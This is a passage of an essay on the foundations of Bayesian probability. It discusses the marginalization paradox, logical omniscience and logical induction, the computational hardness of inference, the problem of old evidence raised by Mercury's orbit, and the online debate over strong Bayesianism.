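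Later writers have mostly tried to locate the faulty step. Wallstrom (2003), in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*, agreed with Jaynes that the trouble came from careless handling of infinities, but did not think his appeal to different information succeeded. Wallstrom locates the mistake in treating Ann's result as the answer for someone who knows only the ratio, which amounts to cancelling one infinite quantity against another. *On the proper treatment of improper distributions* (2017) similarly finds that one can ignore the lifetimes only under a condition this example violates. These analyses remove the formal contradiction, but Ann would still lose her bets.

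Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, found that both sides agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as a limit of proper ones, but they used different limits. Jaynes kept the data fixed while the prior flattened, which leads to 2/3. Stone required the limiting posterior to be a good approximation for the data expected under each proper prior. Stone's kind of limit removes the paradox. It exists for simple problems of location and scale, where the usual ignorance priors work well, but apparently not for many problems with several related variables. Wallstrom therefore thought the paradox remained a serious challenge to objective Bayesianism.

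### What the policy costs

Jaynes's policy resolves the lottery and great circle paradoxes by making people supply a fact they had left out. This causes little trouble in practice, because real lotteries have a finite number of tickets and real instruments have limited precision. But the policy does limit what the robot can believe. If the robot doesn't know how many tickets there are, it needs a prior for that number, and de Finetti complained that any proper prior must put 99% of its probability below some finite limit.

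The policy does not settle the case of the lamps. Jaynes explicitly allowed any limit of proper priors that leads to a proper posterior, and Ann's 2/3 is such a limit. Requiring Stone's kind of limit would exclude it, but would also exclude many of the priors derived from symmetry to represent complete ignorance. In those problems, the robot can't begin from ignorance and needs some real information about how large the quantities are likely to be. Jaynes came close to accepting this in the same draft chapter, where he wrote that statisticians were turning to more complex problems in which prior information is essential and an improper prior would be quite wrong.

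## What the standard asks of limited reasoners

Jaynes kept his robot's problems finite but let it reason about them for as long as it needed. He called it "the most primitive axiom of plausible reasoning" that propositions with the same truth value are equally plausible, and he noted that it may take "immense mathematical labor" to find out which propositions have the same truth value. Jaynes reports that even George Boole, who founded the algebra of propositions, mistook two different propositions for the same one and saw no contradiction in giving them different plausibilities.

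If A entails B, the rules of probability require that P(A) never exceed P(B), even if no one has proved the entailment. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from arithmetic, so the robot must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the robot must give it probability zero. A reasoner who meets this demand for every statement is logically omniscient. Jaynes's wording suggests a weaker demand. He applied the axiom to equivalences "once it is established" that they hold, as if the robot may treat two propositions differently until someone proves them equivalent.

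Cox's and Van Horn's theorems don't require quite this much, because they cover only propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. But the robot must still recognise every propositional tautology, however long.

The betting argument leads to the same demand. A woman who hasn't calculated a remote digit of π might pay 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 7. If the digit isn't 7, the ticket cannot pay in any logically possible case, so anyone who knows the digit can guarantee her a loss. Savage admitted in 1967 that this was a difficulty for his own theory. To comply with the theory, someone betting on such a digit would have to calculate it, even if that cost more than the prize.

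### Possibilities that a person has not ruled out

I. J. Good, who had raised the problem in 1950, later wrote of "dynamic" probabilities, which change through thought alone. In chess, every position is a win, a loss or a draw under perfect play, so an omniscient reasoner would give a win for White probability 0 or 1. A player who studies the position for another minute may reasonably go from 0.5 to 0.8. The concept of dynamic probability describes what people do, but it does not determine which value is reasonable before the analysis is finished.

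The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a milder standard in 1967. In the betting argument, a person is irrational if she accepts bets that lose in every possible case. Hacking counted only the cases she has not yet ruled out. *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (Pettigrew 2020) extends this idea to the accuracy argument and to learning.

Suppose a woman has credences of 0.5 in A, 0.4 in B and 0.3 in C, and hasn't noticed that C is just "A or B". For all she knows, the three could be true or false in any of eight combinations. No set of bets at her odds would lose her money in all eight, so her credences are permissible. Once she notices what C means, only four combinations remain, and if she keeps her credences in A and B, her credence in C must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If she then works out that A and B exclude each other, her credence in C must be 0.9.

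Pettigrew uses a theorem of Good's to answer the objection that this standard rewards laziness, since someone who never thinks never rules anything out. A person who will condition on what she learns never expects to make worse decisions by learning more, so she should think further whenever the expected gain outweighs the effort. If she will win $10 for saying correctly whether a remote digit of π is odd or even, a blind guess is worth $5 to her and a calculated answer $10. She should therefore calculate the digit if she values the effort at less than $5. Similarly, a logic teacher may be at fault for doubting a formula that a beginner can reasonably doubt, because the teacher can check it more easily. A reasoner for whom thinking took no effort would have to know every logical truth, so Pettigrew keeps omniscience as the standard for something like Jaynes's robot but not for people.

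The weakness of Pettigrew's theory is that the person judges the gain from checking by her present credences. If she is 99.9% sure, for no good reason, that the digit is odd, she expects to gain only one cent by checking. The theory then gives no grounds for criticizing her decision not to check or, until she has done the calculation, her 99.9% credence.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues wanted a standard that would rule out such groundless confidence. They treat each mathematical statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the reasoner's probability for it as the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell. Every day, a theorem-proving program adds to a list of proved statements, and computer programs called traders place orders based on the prices.

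A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with the statements proved so far. A trader is efficient if its calculations on day n take no longer than some fixed power of n. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader can exploit it. Such a reasoner can suffer some losses, whereas de Finetti's argument ruled out every sure loss. It must still avoid mistakes with a pattern that a fairly simple program could profit from forever.

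Several good habits follow from it:

- If the price of a statement kept moving from below 40 cents to above 50 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 10 cents each time. The price must therefore settle down.
- If a statement and its denial stayed at 30 and 50 cents, a trader could keep buying both for 80 cents and be sure of $1, without knowing what the statement meant. In the limit, prices must obey the rules of probability.
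- If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents. A trader could profit from a price that kept returning to 5 or 15.
- If a program can quickly generate a list of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n must approach $1, even if its proof will not appear for much longer.

To construct a logical inductor, Garrabrant and colleagues list all the efficient traders, give them budgets and merge their orders into those of a single trader, adding more traders each day. They then search for prices at which this merged trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices always exist because each trader's orders must vary continuously with the prices. Without that condition, traders could buy the statement "the price of this statement today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, so no price would be stable.

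The main weakness is that all these guarantees concern the long run. A logical inductor may misjudge a particular theorem for a very long time, and no program can calculate how long. If one could calculate the day by which any theorem's probability must have passed 99%, 99.9% and so on, we could use those deadlines to find out which statements are theorems, because the probability of an unprovable statement never approaches 100%. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no program can decide which statements are theorems. On any given day, a logical inductor's probabilities may also break the sum and product rules. The algorithm cannot concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision, and it is far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

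"Logical Induction" shows that a reasoner can fall short of omniscience and still meet a precise standard. But a logical inductor still meets that standard if we change the probabilities it assigns on any finite number of days. So nothing a person believes in a lifetime could violate the criterion, which makes it hard to use for criticising anyone.

### The cost of calculating

Even where the logic is easy, the calculations can be too long. Thirty propositions have 2³⁰ possible combinations of true and false, so the robot may need more than a billion probabilities. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that people cannot use conditioning as their general method of changing their minds because the number of probabilities grows so quickly. Jaynes knew about this growth, but replied that a real application almost never needs all the probabilities.

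Independence reduces the number much further. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Bayesian networks in the 1980s. These are diagrams in which arrows point to each proposition from the ones it directly depends on. If none of the 30 propositions depends directly on more than three others, at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers determine the whole distribution.

A distribution that is easy to store can still be hard to compute with. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also quickly solve a huge family of problems in scheduling, logic and other fields, and most computer scientists doubt that any method can. For example, we can give each letter in a logical formula a probability of 1/2 and build a network that computes whether the formula is true. The formula has a positive probability exactly when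 some combination of truth values makes it true, and finding out whether one exists is a standard hard problem.

Approximation is no easier in general. Always answering 1/2 guarantees an error of at most 1/2, but Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing a smaller error is also NP-hard when the probability is conditional on evidence.

These results concern the worst cases. Exact inference is quick in a network that branches like a tree, and in many others sampling gives good answers, though without a guarantee. Defenders of probability can also point out that checking a set of beliefs for logical consistency is NP-hard too, and few people conclude that consistency doesn't matter. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects probability but keeps logic as a standard, though it doesn't help a person who has to act before the calculation can finish.

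### Theories nobody has thought of

More computing power would not help with a hypothesis missing from the list. In 1859 no astronomer could have given general relativity any probability. The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to conceive of the theories that later replaced their own, and that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

Shimony suggested in 1970 that scientists reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above". This keeps them from being too sure of the theories they have. But the catch-all makes no definite predictions, so nobody can supply the likelihood that Bayes' theorem requires, which is the probability of the data if the catch-all is true.

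A reasoner who adds a new theory also has to decide what probability to give it and how to reduce the probabilities of the old ones. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that the old theories' probabilities should keep the same ratios to one another. If two theories have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new one receives 0.2, the old ones fall to 0.48 and 0.32. This rule is sensible, but it doesn't determine the new theory's probability.

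Ray Solomonoff avoided the problem in 1964 with an ideal predictor that gives some prior probability to every pattern a computer program could produce, and more to simpler patterns. It predicts nearly as well as any program could, but no computer can run it. Scientists instead check how well a model fits, as Gelman and Shalizi recommend, and when it fits badly, they have to invent a better one.

### Mercury's orbit

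The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported in 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The difference is about 43 seconds of arc per century. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists still count this as strong evidence for the theory. In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayes' theorem seems to imply otherwise. Let H be the theory and E the observation. By 1915 everyone was certain of E, so P(E) and P(E|H) were both 1, and

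P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E) = P(H)

In 1983 Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, replied that physicists did learn something new in 1915, namely that H entails E. Call this L. Suppose that a physicist gave H a probability of 0.1 before the derivation, and gave L a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.2 if it is false. On learning L, she raises the probability of H to

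(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.25

Garber's reply works only for limited reasoners, because an omniscient reasoner would have known L as soon as Einstein wrote down the theory. L must also be a proposition in its own right. As Pettigrew explains, ruling out the case in which H is true and E is false would change nothing, because someone who is certain of E already gives that case probability zero.

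The reply doesn't cover a student who hears about the theory and the derivation in the same lecture. Mercury's orbit is evidence for that student too, but the student never held an earlier, lower probability for the derivation to raise. Howson argues in *Putting on the Garber Style?* that no approach like Garber's can solve the problem, and that a straightforward classical solution exists. In 2015 Jan Sprenger, and separately Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson, proposed solutions that allow H to explain E without entailing it. *Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* objects that these solutions are either unsound or poorly motivated.

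Jaynes's notation suggests a classical solution, since P(H|X) and P(H|EX) are both defined whether or not anyone knows E. If X is everything physicists knew in 1915 apart from Mercury's orbit, then E makes H more probable, because nothing in X alone would have led them to expect 43 seconds instead of 10 or none. This explains well how strongly the orbit supports the theory, but it is hard to say exactly what belongs in X. Einstein had tested an earlier version of his theory against Mercury's orbit, so without that observation he might have believed and proposed something different. The classical solution also doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence rose in November 1915 without any new observation, which Garber's account does.

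### An ideal to approach

The rules of probability could be a standard for belief even if nobody can follow them in full and therefore, because "ought" implies "can", nobody ought to. Perfect play is this kind of standard in chess, where a move can be a mistake even if no human player could have found the right one. Lyle Zynda argued in 1996 that an unattainable ideal can guide people as long as they can compare how far they fall short of it. Julia Staffel developed this view in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), using measures of how incoherent a person's beliefs are. She showed that people who become less incoherent in the right way also become more accurate and less open to sure losses.

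The right way matters, because some steps towards coherence make beliefs worse. Suppose a student has credences of 0.9 in P and 0.3 in Q, and then learns that P and Q are equivalent. She could remove the conflict in several ways:

| Credences in P and Q | Squared error if both are true | Squared error if both are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 (unchanged) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
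| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The second and third options might make her much less accurate. Only the last, the nearest pair of equal credences, is sure to make her more accurate, and she can work this out without knowing whether P is true.

A person with hundreds of beliefs probably couldn't find the nearest coherent set, since even deciding whether a list of probabilities is coherent is NP-hard. She may know that her beliefs conflict and still make them worse by repairing the first conflict she notices. Similarly, a chess sacrifice that wins with perfect play is bad advice for a beginner who won't find the next ten moves. Lazic's 2026 argument about legal proof also leaves a gap between the standard for judging conclusions and a good method for reaching them. Coherent probabilities may be the right standard for judging a jury's conclusions, but a jury with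 two days to deliberate might do better by comparing the two main stories than by trying to make all its judgements cohere.

### Strong Bayesianism and its critics

Writers on rationality have had much the same argument online, especially on LessWrong. *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Van Horn's post about his theorem, defends what he calls strong Bayesianism, the view that probability theory provides the only consistent rules for inference of any kind. Van Horn does not object to frequentist methods for questions about repeated events, but he thinks such questions are a narrow class and that researchers usually want to know what to conclude and how confident to be.

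Critics such as Chapman regard probability as one tool among several. Some comments under Van Horn's post make a related point about priors. One commenter would avoid quantifiers by having a prior over all possible states of the world, including ravens. Another objects that nobody could hold so many probabilities. One answer is that a prior can cover infinitely many cases and still be described very briefly, as a uniform prior between 0 and 1 can, but a further comment calls this a special case. The discussion then turns to a small world of ten ravens and ten crows, where the full prior is finite and manageable. The reply is that anyone who works this way has to keep switching priors from one small problem to the next, and that this method "is not strong Bayes".

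Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays made Bayesianism popular on LessWrong, answered the toolbox view in 2018 by distinguishing laws from tools. He argued that probability theory describes the best possible answer, whether or not anyone can calculate it, and that practical methods succeed to the extent that they come close to it. Similarly, nobody can build a perfectly efficient engine, but thermodynamics sets a limit that no engine can beat and helps explain why some engines are better than others. Richard Ngo, also a LessWrong writer, objected in 2020 that a reasoner with unlimited computing power may be a poor model for one without it.

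The parallel with engines is imperfect. An engineer can calculate how far an engine falls short of its maximum possible efficiency, but nobody can calculate how far a scientist with vague opinions and an incomplete list of theories falls short of ideal reasoning, partly because the ideal answer depends on a prior. Researchers trust the weighted count in Robins and Ritov's health survey because of a proof about its errors, not because anyone has shown that it approximates what a perfect Bayesian would conclude.

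But the critics also need a way to choose between their tools. When similar problems recur, they can compare how often each tool has failed. For a problem that comes up only once, they have to judge how likely each tool is to fail, and that judgement is a degree of belief.
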